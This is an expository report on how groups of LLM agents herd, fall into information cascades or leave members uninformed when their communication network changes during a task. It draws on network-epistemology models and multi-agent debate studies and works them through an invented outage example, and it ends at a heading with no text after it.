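# Herding and uninformed agents in groups of AI agents whose communication network changes during a task

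## What does it mean for a group of AI agents to herd, or for an agent to stay uninformed?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text in reply to text. An AI agent is an LLM that receives a task, and often messages from other agents, and produces an answer. Developers increasingly put several agents on the same task and let them read one another's answers, hoping the group will catch mistakes that a single agent would miss. One common form of this is called multi-agent debate. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (Motger, Oriol and colleagues, 2026) reviews 141 studies of it, the earliest from 2023. Most of these studies gave the agents questions about general knowledge, mathematics or logic. Others used debate to diagnose medical conditions, write code, or spot phishing and fake news.

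Groups of people have tried the same thing for much longer, and economists, sociologists and philosophers have modeled how it goes wrong. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman calls this field network epistemology, the study of how the pattern of contacts in a group affects what its members believe. Two of the failures it describes matter here. Members can convince each other of a false answer, and a member can miss evidence that the group already has.

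### One deliberation, step by step

*TodyComm* (Fan, Tognoli and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Several agents receive the same question, each with a role such as analyst or critic. In round 1, each agent answers alone. In each later round, it receives the question again with messages from the agents it may read in that round, and writes a new answer. After a set number of rounds, a final step combines the last answers into one.

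A message here is plain text. In *GoAgent* (2026), a link from one agent to another means that the system appends the first agent's response to the second agent's prompt, the text that the model takes as input. The second agent has no other access to what the first agent knows. If the first agent names a cause but omits the log line that supports it, the second agent receives the conclusion without the evidence.

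Designs differ in when agents write and how the debate ends. Of the 151 designs that Motger and colleagues counted across 141 studies, 47.0% let agents write at the same time and 42.4% make them take turns, so the first speakers can sway everyone after them. Among the 97 designs with an explicit closing rule, 46.4% take a majority vote and 20.6% continue until all agents agree or reach a limit on rounds. In other designs, a separate agent reads the debate and acts as judge.

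### Six agents and an outage

In the communication graph, each point is an agent and each link is a channel through which one agent can read another's output. Links have a direction because A may read B without B reading A. An agent's neighbours are the agents whose output it reads in the current round.

Finding the cause of a software failure is a good example, and people already use agents for it. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) describes how up to five specialist agents worked on each incident at Volvo Autonomous Solutions, which runs driverless mining trucks. The example below is invented and simpler.

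An online shop goes down at 02:14, and six agents, A to F, look for the cause. All six have the same timeline, which shows that a new software release went out a few minutes earlier. Each agent also has its own log, but only F's contains anything useful. It shows that a security certificate expired at 02:14 and the database began refusing connections. In round 1, A to E blame the release, while F correctly blames the certificate.

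In rounds 2 to 4 each agent reads one other agent's answer from the round before, and the system changes who that is:

| Agent | Reads in round 2 | Reads in round 3 | Reads in round 4 | Has the log entry at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | B | C | no |
| B | C | A | A | no |
| C | D | D | E | yes |
| D | E | C | B | no |
| E | D | F | F | yes |
| F | E | E | E | yes, from the start |

Suppose every agent that has the entry repeats it in each answer. E gets it from F in round 3, and C gets it from E in round 4. D reads E in round 2, one round before E has the entry. A reads C in round 4 but receives C's answer from round 3, when C still blamed the release. The final vote splits three to three.

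Taken together, the links from the three rounds form chains from F to every other agent, and if all of those links had stayed open from round 2 on, everyone would have had the entry by round 4. But A, B and D lacked a time-respecting path, a chain of links that occur in the right order for a message to travel along it. *QueenBee* (2026) uses a drawing that makes such paths visible. It shows each agent once per round, with arrows from a sender in one round to its readers in the next. In round 3 of the outage, the graph is also split into pieces. A and B read only each other, as do C and D, and E and F. Each pair is a component, a set of agents that are linked to one another, directly or through other members, and to no one outside the set.

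In a second version of the case, with a different graph, every agent reads all five others in every round. F quotes the log entry in full, so every agent sees the evidence. But each of the first five agents sees four others who blame the release and one who does not, and F sees all five blame the release despite what its own log shows. F changes its answer, the others keep theirs, and all six name the release. This is a wrong consensus, which means that the whole group, or a connected part of it, agrees on a false answer. More links would not have helped, because every agent was already reading all the others.

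An open channel does not guarantee that agents share their evidence. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 tasks structured like the outage. The facts that all agents share favour a wrong option, and the facts that point to the right one are scattered among the agents, who do not know that their information differs. Across 15 models, groups reached 30.1% accuracy after discussion, against 80.7% for single agents that had all the facts from the start. The agents could use a scattered fact once one of them had stated it, but they mostly discussed what everyone already knew and did not ask what else the others might know. If F had never mentioned its log, its five readers would have been as badly off as D was on the changing graph.

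### Herding, cascades and shared error

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, warn that economists use the word "herding" in several senses. In their survey, a herd exists once all agents behave alike from some point on, which need not be a mistake. If agents could see the evidence of those who chose before them, and not only the choices, the evidence would accumulate until they all chose the right option, and that would also be a herd. Here, herding has a narrower meaning, which is that agents adopt what others chose and give too little weight to their own evidence, as F does in the second version of the outage.

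In an information cascade, agents' choices no longer depend on their private evidence. Suppose the six agents spoke in turn and heard only the causes named so far. After enough of them had said "release", the next would say "release" whatever its own log showed, and the others would learn nothing new from its choice. Bikhchandani and colleagues count this as a cascade only if it is the agent's best choice given what it knows. Zollman concludes that fully rational individuals can agree on a wrong answer even though their combined evidence pointed to the right one. An agent can therefore give its own evidence a weight that is right for that agent but too low for the group.

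*Quickest Time Herding and Detection for Optimal Social Learning* (2010) shows that a cascade implies a herd, but a herd can form without a cascade because agents' beliefs can keep changing while their choices stay the same. In that case, a strong enough log entry could still lead an agent to choose differently.

Agents can also agree on a false answer without any contact. A shared error is a mistake that several agents make independently, for instance because they run on the same model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models that did not see one another's answers. When they got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 0.843, below the best single model's 0.905, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

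Using models from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares nearly 2,500 pairs of models on a public set of benchmarks. When both models in a pair erred, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, and coming from the same company raised that rate by only about two percentage points. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all failed the same six of 46 science questions, and that when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both gave it with high confidence. With so few questions, this result is only suggestive.

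When six agents all give the same wrong answer, they may have copied one another, or each may have made the same mistake alone. The final record is identical in both cases. They can be distinguished only by using the independent baseline, which is the set of answers the same agents give when they cannot see one another.

In the outage, round 1 serves as that baseline. The timeline that all the agents had misled five of them into blaming the release before they read anyone else's view, so five of the six wrong votes at the end are shared error and only F's is herding. A reader who saw only the unanimous result would probably attribute more of the votes to herding. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, make the same kind of comparison on a large scale. For each of 13 models, they had 1,440 agents choose and recommend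 songs from a list of 48 without seeing any other agent's choice. They then ran 16 separate "worlds" of 720 agents each, in which every agent saw how many recommendations each song had collected so far in its own world. The distance between a world's recommendations and the baseline measures herding. The worlds started out alike, so the spread between them shows how far early accidents determined the result. An error shared by all copies of a model would also appear in the baseline, so it would not count as herding.

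Seegers and colleagues take this precaution by running each analyst in a separate session and showing only one of them the cause that the human reporter suspects. Their system ranks a cause higher when several analysts reach it independently. Agreement among the analysts is some evidence for a cause, because they could not copy each other. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all start from the same condensed summary of the vehicle's recording, which could mislead them all.

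The effective sample size measures how much of a group's agreement is real support. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the group's final opinion as a weighted average of its members' first opinions, with weights that add up to 1. The effective sample size is 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights, which gives the number of equally weighted independent opinions that would be as informative. If six agents count equally, the result is 6. If one agent carries half the weight and the other five carry a tenth each, the sum of squares is 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30, and the effective sample size is about 3.3. The formula assumes that the agents' first errors are independent, so it accounts for herding but not for shared error.

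The communication graph alone does not determine the weights, because an agent may have five messages in its prompt and follow only one of them. Liu and colleagues distinguish this graph from an influence graph, which records who shapes whose opinion.

### Two uses of "uninformed"

*Temporal Network Epistemology* (Michalski, Serwata and colleagues, 2022) uses "uninformed" in two ways, both for agents that evidence does not reach. The paper simulates learning among students whose contacts changed from day to day, using a version of the Bala-Goyal model of learning from neighbours. Each simulated student has a credence, the probability from 0 to 1 that it gives to a claim. A student who loses all contacts for a while keeps the old credence until a contact returns. Others have contacts, but none with any evidence, so they have no reason to change their minds. The paper lists "uninformed agents"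 among the effects that appear once the network changes, along with components that settle on different answers.

The introduction to the same paper mentions "neutral or uninformed agents" who can keep committed camps from winning over a whole group, an effect biologists have also described in animals. In that phrase, "uninformed" means having no opinion to begin with. A, B and D in the outage do have an opinion, possibly a firm one, but they lack the log entry. From here on, unless the text says otherwise, an uninformed agent is one that ends the task without evidence the group holds, because that evidence never reached it.

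### Fixed graphs, graphs chosen for each task, and changing graphs

Yue, Bhandari and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs*, sort agent systems by whether their structure is set before deployment, once for each task before the agents start, or during the run. Communication graphs can be sorted the same way.

With a fixed graph, the developer decides in advance which agents can read which others, and the links stay the same for every task. Motger and colleagues found fixed graphs in 88.7% of designs and changing links in 9.9%. In 72.2% of designs, every agent could read every other. The search behind these figures ended in July 2025, so they leave out newer systems.

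Other systems choose a graph once for each task. *GoAgent* generates one from the question, so an algebra problem and a medical problem can get different teams and links.

A changing graph has links that differ between rounds of the same task, as in the table above. *DyTopo* (2026) describes a system that rebuilds the graph in every round by matching what some agents say they need with what others say they can offer. Such systems are still a minority. Of the eleven methods that Fan and colleagues compare, including their own, four choose links again in each round while the agents are answering. Fan and colleagues leave out methods that only draw links at random from fixed probabilities. This report counts graphs with randomly redrawn links as changing, because it makes no difference to an agent that misses a log entry whether a rule or chance removed the link.

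The rest of this report is about graphs that change during a task. It uses fixed graphs and graphs chosen for each task as comparisons. Fixed graphs appear often because the theory was developed on them. In most of the models that Zollman reviews, the network is given and does not change.

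## How does a group learn from its neighbours when the network stays the same?

In the outage, the agents never went back for more evidence. In most investigations, agents keep gathering evidence, and their beliefs determine what they find. An agent that blames the release will next check the release's code changes instead of the certificates.

Bala and Goyal (1998), in *Learning from Neighbours*, built the standard model of how agents learn from each other in a fixed network. In every round, each agent chooses an action, receives a payoff that depends partly on chance, and sees what its neighbours chose and received. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, which sets how far a piece of evidence should move a belief. In the next round, it takes the action it expects to have the highest payoff. The model's simulations are about farmers deciding whether to plant a new crop.

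These agents never try an action they think is worse just to learn about it. They also learn only from the results of their neighbours' choices, not from the choices themselves, although a neighbour who sticks with an unpopular crop may well have seen evidence in its favour. Bala and Goyal (1996) made these assumptions in *Learning from Neighbors*, the working paper behind the article, to keep the mathematics manageable. Information cascades cannot occur in the model because they start when agents draw conclusions from the choices they observe.

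The agents also don't pass on results they have read, unlike in the outage, where C got the log entry because E repeated it. An agent's result reaches only its neighbours, and it affects agents further away only by changing what those neighbours try next.

### Two options and one update formula

Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), applied the model to scientists choosing between two treatments. The old treatment succeeds half the time, and every scientist knows this, so using it provides no new information. The new one succeeds with probability either p or 1 − p, where p is above one half, and the scientists do not know which. Each scientist has a credence c that the new treatment is better. If c is above 0.5, the scientist uses the new treatment on n patients that round, and otherwise uses the old one. In the simulations, the new treatment is actually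 better.

After s successes in n trials of the new treatment, the new credence c′ is:

c′ = c / ( c + (1 − c) × ((1 − p) / p)^(2s − n) )

The exponent 2s − n is the number of successes minus the number of failures. Each success multiplies the odds, c / (1 − c), by p / (1 − p), and each failure divides them by the same number. Neighbours' trials count the same as the agent's own, so s and n include every trial the agent saw in the round.

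Suppose the new treatment succeeds 55% of the time, the agents know that the rate is either 55% or 45%, and one agent has a credence of 0.6 that it is 55%. Its odds are 1.5. Each success multiplies them by 0.55 / 0.45, or about 1.22, and each failure divides them by the same factor. The agent runs ten trials and gets three successes. That is four more failures than successes, so its odds are divided by 1.22 four times, or by about 2.23 in total. The odds fall to 0.67 and the credence to about 0.40, so the agent goes back to the old treatment.

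A treatment that works 55% of the time gives three successes or fewer in about 10% of batches of ten, so this result is not very rare. A batch with four successes would have left the agent at 0.501, and it would have kept testing.

An agent working alone cannot recover from this, because using the old treatment gives it no information about the new one. Zollman attributes the trap both to this and to the agents' need to seek out evidence. If they received results regardless of what they believed, an unlucky batch would do only temporary harm.

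### How one batch can stop a whole component

Now suppose six agents all read one another and all start at 0.6. In round 1, A gets three successes out of ten and the other five get five each, slightly below the average of 5.5. Every agent sees the combined total of 28 successes and 32 failures. The surplus of four failures lowers every credence to 0.40, and all six stop using the new treatment. No further evidence about it will arrive, so the wrong consensus is permanent.

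If the six had not shared their results, only A would have stopped. The other five had as many successes as failures and would have stayed at 0.6. The chance that all six agents stop in the first round is about one in a million if they act separately and about 12% if they pool their results.

The group goes wrong because all the agents respond to the same misleading evidence at the same time, when a few more trials would probably have corrected it. This is not herding, because each agent responds correctly to the evidence it has, without copying a choice or underweighting its own results.

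Put the same agents in a ring, so that each reads only the agent on either side, and the first round goes differently. A's bad batch reaches B and F but not C, D and E, who carry on. Suppose each of those three then gets six successes in round 2:

| | A | B and F | C and E | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| After round 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| After round 2 | 0.40 | 0.501 | 0.77 | 0.83 |

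B reads C's new results and F reads E's, which is just enough for B and F to resume testing. A has seen nothing new yet, but it will read B and F in round 3. The ring protected the group by keeping A's results from half of the agents for a while, but it also delayed the encouraging results from reaching A.

### What the long run guarantees

Bala and Goyal proved that in a connected society, where a chain of observation runs from every agent to every other, all agents end up with the same expected payoff, with probability 1. An agent that observes another forever learns the payoff of the other's action, so it ends up doing at least as well. Because chains run in both directions between any two agents, each does at least as well as the other, and therefore all do equally well.

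Agents can earn equal payoffs without having found the best action, as when all six go back to the old treatment. This can always happen in a finite group, because a long enough run of failures will put off even the most optimistic member, and there is some chance that every member has such a run. Bala and Goyal therefore asked when an infinitely large group is sure to find the best action.

Even a very large group can fail to learn, as the "royal family" example shows. Infinitely many agents stand in a line, and each reads the agent on either side. Everyone also reads the same five agents, the royal family. All agents start out slightly in favour of the new action, and each tries it once per round. For a success rate of 55%, this means a starting credence between 0.5 and 0.599. The chance that all five royals fail in round 1 is 0.45 to the fifth power, or about 1.8%. If they do, every agent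 sees at least five failures and at most three successes, its own and those of its two neighbours. A surplus of two failures is enough to lower any credence in the starting range to below 0.5, so every agent gives up the new action.

At that point the group as a whole has infinitely many results, 55% of them successes, which is enough to settle the question, but no agent has seen more than eight. Without the royal family, the same line is sure to learn the truth, so the extra links made the group worse off. The 1.8% covers only failure in the first round, and the total risk is higher.

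The guarantee for groups without a royal family depends on local independence, which Bala and Goyal define as two agents having neighbourhoods that do not overlap. Suppose there are infinitely many such agents, none with more than some fixed number of neighbours, and all optimistic enough at the start. Each has at least some positive chance, λ, of never seeing enough bad results to stop. Since they see different results, the chance that m of them all stop is at most (1 − λ) to the power m, which approaches zero as m grows. Only one agent needs to continue, because the equal-payoff theorem then implies that everyone else does equally well in the long run. In the worked case, a lone agent at 0.6 has at least a 55% chance of never stopping, so the chance that six such agents working independently all stop is below 1%. In simulated rings without a royal family, the failure rate also fell roughly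 exponentially as the ring grew.

Either of two other conditions is enough for a group with a royal family to learn. The first is that starting credences vary so much that, for any level of confidence short of certainty, some agent is at least that confident in the truth. Some agent will then keep believing the truth despite the royal family's bad luck. The second applies when there are infinitely many optimistic agents whose neighbourhoods overlap only in the royal family. It requires that the best action can occasionally produce a result strong enough to outweigh any given amount of bad news. Trials that only succeed or fail do not meet this second condition. If the best action succeeds 55% of the time, for example, one success multiplies the odds by at most 1.22. Bala and Goyal do not claim that their conditions cover every case in which groups learn.

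The royal family can also mislead agents who reason more thoroughly than these do. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2018), in *Asymptotic Learning on Bayesian Social Networks*, studied agents who see their neighbours' guesses and work out everything those guesses imply. If all links run both ways and private signals vary continuously in strength, the chance that everyone settles on the truth approaches 1 as the network grows. But when many agents read the royals and the royals read almost nobody, the group can fail however large it is. Mossel, Sly and Tamuz (2015) found that strategic agents, who take later rounds into account, can fail in the same way. People seem prone to the same failure. In the experiment by Choi, Goyal and colleagues, in *Learning in Networks*, participants saw their neighbours' guesses and revised their own, and a royal-family network was more likely to sustain a wrong consensus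 than two other large networks.

An agent can also stay uninformed on a connected network that never changes. Bala and Goyal describe two tightly connected groups joined by one link, and two actions that are equally good, though no agent knows this. Each group starts out preferring a different action. With positive probability, each keeps its own action forever, because the agent at the border sees far more results from its own group. The two border agents learn the truth about both actions. The other agents never see results from the other group, and nobody relays them, so they stay uninformed permanently. This does no harm here because the actions are equally good. When everyone observes everyone, the two groups always end up choosing the same action.

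### Are sparser networks more reliable?

The royal family example does not show whether the problem is the few agents at the centre or the number of links, so Zollman simulated finite groups on three networks: the ring, the wheel (a ring in which one agent is linked to everyone) and the complete network, in which everyone reads everyone. He gave agents random starting credences and ran each setting 10,000 times. At every size he tried, groups on the ring found the better treatment most often, followed by those on the wheel and then those on the complete network. When groups on the complete network did succeed, they were much the fastest.

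He then ran every possible network of three to six agents. Among those with six, the best single predictor of success was density, the share of possible links that exist, and less dense networks succeeded more often. How unevenly the links were spread made no difference, which suggests that the number of links mattered rather than the central agent. The success rates all lay between roughly 80% and 90%, and a small gain in reliability could take much more time. Four of the five most reliable networks would have split in two if they had lost any one link, while the five fastest had all or nearly all possible links.

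Zollman also compared runs on the complete six-agent network with runs on the most reliable one. After disappointing results, about four times as many agents changed treatment in the complete network as in the other. When only one agent was still testing, the complete network was almost three times as likely to have nobody testing a round later. Shared results had pulled everyone's credence closer to 0.5, where a single batch could change which treatment they chose.

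Zollman reported that the order of the three networks stayed the same whatever the gap between the treatments' success rates. He had given the new treatment a success rate of 0.501 against 0.5 for the other, with 1,000 trials per batch. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) checked his claim in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* by rerunning the model with other values, at least 10,000 times per setting. In groups of ten, the ring's advantage over the complete network, which they call the Zollman effect, shrank to less than two percentage points when the new treatment's success rate was 0.51, and to zero from 0.525 upwards.

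The update formula shows why such a small change matters. At 0.501, a batch of 1,000 with exactly the expected number of successes multiplies the odds by only 1.008, while chance typically moves them about 13% up or down. At 0.51 the expected batch multiplies the odds by about 2.2, and at 0.525 by about 150. At 0.525 a few batches are enough to settle the question on any network, so hiding some of them only causes delay.

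Smaller batches make the problem harder again. Ten trials at 0.51 give a factor of 1.008, the same as Zollman's thousand trials at 0.501, and Rosenstock and colleagues found a larger effect with smaller batches. The worked case has a factor of 1.22, so it is easier than Zollman's problem but harder than 1,000 trials at 0.51.

Larger groups have less need for the protection of a sparse network, because they collect more evidence per round. With 100 agents at Zollman's settings, the complete network succeeded in 99.12% of runs and the ring in all of them. But the ring needed 1,977 rounds on average and the complete network only 20, so few groups would choose the ring to gain less than one percentage point.

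Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the effect reverse in this model, so the original finding holds for small groups with little evidence and options that are hard to tell apart. Even there, they doubt that cutting links is the best remedy, since it seems odd to withhold data from agents who have too little of it. The group could instead keep testing going without hiding results by including stubborn agents or agents who sometimes test the option they think is worse, or by requiring a minimum amount of data before anyone abandons an option. In a related model with a different payoff scheme and agents who explore at random, complete networks did better than rings once the agents explored enough.

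In his later survey, Zollman agrees that limiting information slows consensus and helps only on difficult problems. He also cites several experiments in which groups of people searching for a good solution among many did better when each member saw less of what the others had found. These experiments are some evidence that the effect exists outside simulations, though their tasks differ from choosing between two treatments.

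The time a sparse network takes is a serious objection to using one in groups of AI agents. Such groups are small, which favours the Zollman effect, but they often stop after a set number of rounds. On a problem as hard as Zollman's, a sparse network takes hundreds of rounds to reach agreement, so a group that stops after five would learn more slowly without becoming more reliable.

### Agents who want to agree

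So far, every agent has aimed only to choose the better option. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (Weatherall and O'Connor, 2018) adds a preference for matching neighbours. An agent still estimates how well each option works, but then adds a bonus to each estimate. The bonus is the number of neighbours who chose that option in the last round minus the number who chose the other, all multiplied by a constant k. The agent takes the option with the higher total. This builds herding into the agent, since a large enough k makes it follow the majority of its neighbours even against its own evidence.

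In simulations on random connected networks of ten agents, with success rates of 0.55 and 0.5, groups ended up using the better option in 96% of runs when k was 0.0005. When k was 0.1, they did so in only 55% of runs, and in 44% everyone used the worse option. At k = 0.1, the bonus from a majority of one neighbour shifts the comparison between the options by 0.2, four times the real difference between them. Agents are then mostly matching one another, and chance decides which option they match on. Groups with more options did even worse. At k = 0.5, they found the best of three options in 34% of runs, the best of four in 25% and the best of five in 19%, about what they would get by picking at random.

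Agents can also act alike while holding different opinions. At k = 1, all ten agents did the same thing in 99% of runs, but they shared the same opinion in only about 16%. In some runs everyone used the worse option even though some agents knew the other was better. Because those agents never acted on what they knew, their neighbours got no evidence from them. F behaves like one of these agents in the second version of the outage, where it reads its log correctly but still names the release.

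The shape of the network matters much more when agents want to conform. At k = 0.1, the ring reached the better option in 87% of runs and the wheel in only 57%. In a ring, an agent between two neighbours who disagree feels no net pressure, so it chooses based on the evidence. The agent at the centre of a wheel has the most influence and is under the most pressure. Networks made of two tight groups joined by one link could stay split permanently, with one group using the worse option. This happened in 25% to 50% of runs when the wish to conform was strong enough.

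More conformity led to worse choices across most networks and settings, but it helped in a few cases. In a ring, it could speed up the spread of the better option with little loss of accuracy. In a complete network whose members sometimes ignored the pressure to conform and tried the option they privately favoured, strong conformity improved results because it made minority opinions last longer.

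### Agents who distrust one another

*Scientific Polarization* (O'Connor and Weatherall, 2017) instead changes how much agents trust each other's evidence. The agents want only the truth and see everyone's results, but each one doubts evidence from agents whose credence is far from its own. It reasons that an agent so wrong about the main question may also be careless with data.

They replaced Bayes' rule with Jeffrey's rule, a version for evidence that may not be genuine. The agent works out what its credence would be if the reported result were real and what it would be if it were not, and averages the two, weighted by how likely it thinks the result is. That likelihood is

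1 − min(1, d × m) × (1 − P)

where P is the probability the agent gave to the result beforehand, d is the distance between the two credences, and m sets how quickly trust falls with distance. An agent's distance from itself is zero, so it fully trusts its own results. Once d × m reaches 1, the report changes nothing. With m = 2, an agent ignores anyone whose credence differs from its own by half or more.

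Small gaps between agents' beliefs can grow by themselves. In one illustration, two agents start with credences of 0.6 and 0.3 in the new option. The more confident one tests it, gets good results and rises to 0.88. The sceptic only partly trusts the report and rises to 0.45. Both move towards the truth, but the gap grows from 0.3 to 0.43, so the sceptic will trust the next report even less. Once the gap is wide enough, the sceptic stops changing its credence, because it ignores the agents who run tests and, with a credence below 0.5, runs none itself.

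Without distrust, these groups always reached a consensus. With distrust, 40% of runs across all of O'Connor and Weatherall's settings ended in agreement on the truth, 10% in agreement on the false answer and 50% in a lasting split. They warn against reading much into the exact shares, which depend on the range of settings. More distrust produced more splits, and more agents held the false answer when a group split. With m = 1, no agent ever ignores another completely and a lasting split is impossible, but consensus still took two to three times as long.

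The evidence reached the sceptics, so they are not uninformed agents, but they end up just as badly off. More links would not help them.

*Ignorance in Social Networks* extends this work and similarly finds that a group takes longer to reach the truth when agents discount what their neighbours tell them. Density was the best predictor in Zollman's six-agent groups, but this paper also finds that ignorance lasts longer in some networks than in others with the same density and a different shape.

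## How does herding start when agents see conclusions but not evidence?

In the Bala-Goyal model, agents see the results of their neighbours' trials. Agents in many groups share less. An agent may hear that another blames the release without hearing what the other found in its log. The verdict is still evidence, because an agent that blames the release probably has a reason. Two papers from 1992 showed that agents who make this reasonable inference can all end up wrong, however many of them there are.

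Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, describes 100 people who choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants. Beforehand, everyone gives the one on the left a 51% chance of being better. Each person also has a private tip, all tips are equally reliable, and 99 of them favour the one on the right. The only person with a tip for the left happens to choose first and goes left. The second person infers that tip, which cancels their own, so they go left because of the 51%. They would have gone left whatever their tip, so the third person learns nothing from their choice. The third person is therefore in the same position as the second, as is everyone after them, and all 100 go left. If the second person had followed their own tip, the third would have gone right and so would everyone after. Banerjee calls the harm the second person does to the rest a herd externality.

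In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992), Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch independently reached the same conclusion using a model with easier calculations.

### Why a lead of two is enough

Suppose the six agents in the outage take turns naming a cause. The cause is either the release or the certificate, and both are equally likely at the start. Each agent's log points to the true cause two times in three, and the logs err independently. An agent hears every cause named before its turn but doesn't see the other agents' logs. If it finds the two causes equally likely, it names the one its own log points to.

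A log is twice as likely to point to a cause if that cause is the true one, so it doubles the odds of that cause. Agent A names the cause its log points to. If A says "release", B starts from odds of 2 to 1 for the release. B's own log either raises the odds to 4 to 1 or brings them back to even, in which case B follows its log. Either way, B's choice reveals what its log shows.

If A and B both say "release", C starts with odds of 4 to 1 in favor of the release. A log that points to the certificate lowers those odds only to 2 to 1, so C says "release" whatever its log shows. D knows this, so it learns nothing from C's answer. It starts from the same 4 to 1 and also says "release", as does every agent after it. If A and B disagree, their logs cancel, and C starts with the same odds A had. An agent therefore ignores its own log once one cause is two answers ahead of the other.

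The chance of a wrong cascade follows from taking the choices in pairs. Starting from a tie, both logs are right with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and both are wrong with probability 1/9. With probability 4/9 they disagree, and the next pair starts from a tie again. If w is the chance that the group ends in a wrong cascade, then

w = 1/9 + (4/9) × w

which gives w = 1/5. For logs that are right with probability p, the chance of a correct cascade is p² / (p² + (1 − p)²). Wu, Poojary and Berry (2025), in *Observational Learning with a Budget*, derive this as a special case of a model in which signals can be more accurate in one state of the world than in the other.

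In the 1992 version by Bikhchandani and colleagues, an undecided agent tosses a coin instead. B's choice then no longer reveals its log with certainty, and the chance of a wrong cascade rises from 1/5 to 2/7. An agent that arrives late is right 71% of the time, only slightly better than the 67% it would achieve alone. In their 2021 survey, Bikhchandani and colleagues note that a slightly overconfident second agent would help everyone after it, because it would always follow its own log.

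### What a cascade costs, and what ends it

Cascades form quickly, after 3.6 choices on average, and the chance that none has formed after six choices is only 9%. In a group of six, they reduce accuracy only slightly. The sixth agent is right about 77% of the time, compared with 79% if it saw all six logs. The gap widens as the group grows. With 20 agents, the last one is right 80% of the time in the cascade model and about 94% of the time if it sees all the logs. With 100, its accuracy is still 80% in the cascade model, but it would almost certainly be right if it saw all the logs.

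These figures assume that all logs are equally informative. A small group can lose much more accuracy if the first agent to speak is slightly better informed and the others know it. If A's log is right 68% of the time and the others' logs 67%, B follows A even when B's own log disagrees, and so does every other agent. The whole group is then right 68% of the time instead of 80%. The survey mentions a traditional safeguard from the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, where judges voted in reverse order of seniority.

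Cascades are also easy to break. An agent that has heard fifty others say "release" knows no more than one that has heard two, because only the first two choices carried information. If someone shows the whole group one new log that points to the certificate, the odds in favor of the release fall from 4:1 to 2:1. The next agent whose own log also points to the certificate will follow that log. A private log can also break the cascade if it is strong enough. Wu and colleagues note that learning can always fail when signals have limited strength, while earlier work with signals of unlimited strength found that agents learn the truth with probability 1.

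A cascade and the failure in the Bala-Goyal model both leave a group stuck, but for different reasons. Once Zollman's agents all return to the old treatment, nobody produces evidence about the new one. In a cascade, each new agent brings a new log, so the agents together eventually hold enough evidence to settle the question, but nobody passes it on. Sharing evidence therefore made Zollman's small groups more likely to stop testing too early, but it would prevent a wrong cascade from lasting.

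Agents can also avoid cascades by giving more precise answers. In the example, C's credence in the release is 0.89 if its log agrees with A and B, and 0.67 if it does not. If C reported this credence instead of a verdict, D could work out what C's log showed. But adding only a few more options can make the problem worse, as the 2021 survey shows. Suppose agents may answer 0, 0.5 or 1, and are penalized by the squared distance between their answer and the truth. A single log gives A a credence of 0.67 or 0.33. Both are closest to 0.5, so A answers 0.5 whatever its log shows, and so does every agent after it.

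### Averaging opinions

Agents that report credences need a way to combine them. A common model, due to the statistician Morris DeGroot, has each agent replace its opinion in every round with a weighted average of the opinions it reads, which may include its own:

pᵢ(t) = Tᵢ₁ × p₁(t − 1) + … + Tᵢₙ × pₙ(t − 1)

Here pᵢ(t) is agent i's opinion in round t, and Tᵢⱼ is the weight that i gives to agent j. Each agent's weights add up to 1 and never change.

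Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, asked when this simple rule leads a large group to the truth. If every agent pays attention to every other, directly or through a chain of agents, and opinions do not keep swapping back and forth, the agents converge on a weighted average of their first opinions. Each agent's weight in that average is its influence, which is greater when influential agents pay attention to it.

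Golub and Jackson assume that each agent's first opinion equals the truth plus an independent error that is zero on average. They prove that, as the group grows, its final opinion approaches the truth if and only if the influence of the most influential agent shrinks to zero. This condition is met when all agents weight everyone equally, but not when everyone listens to only one agent, because the group then ends up with that agent's error.

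Zollman's wheel, with its one central agent, also fails. If each agent gives equal weight to itself and to each neighbour, an agent's influence is proportional to the number of agents it reads, including itself. With six agents, the central one has about a quarter of the influence. As the wheel grows, the central agent's share falls towards a fifth but stays above it, so the effective sample size stays under 25 however many agents there are. On a plain ring, the effective sample size equals the number of agents.

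Averaging also wastes strong evidence. In the Bala-Goyal model, one agent that keeps testing the better option can eventually convince the others. Under DeGroot's rule, if five agents have a credence of 0.8 that the release is to blame and F, which has the decisive log, has a credence of 0.05, equal weights move all six to 0.675, so F ends up blaming the release too.

The problem gets worse if some agents start without an opinion. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents*, a 2016 draft, extends the model to include them. It finds that a signal's weight then depends on how much of the network is closer to the agent holding it than to any other agent with a signal. The final opinion may reflect only a fraction of the signals, even on networks where ordinary averaging would use them all.

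Whether people average or reason more carefully seems to depend on who they are. In *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri put participants in networks of seven, where they repeatedly guessed an answer after seeing their neighbours' previous guesses. The researchers compared Bayesian reasoning with a version of DeGroot's rule in which people follow the majority. They estimated that 10% of participants in Indian villages were Bayesian, against 50% of students in Mexico City, though both estimates are imprecise. The paper defines a clan as a set of people who each have more links inside the set than outside it. If majority followers in a clan all agree on a wrong answer, they never change their minds, because each has more neighbours who agree than could disagree.

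### Counting the same evidence twice

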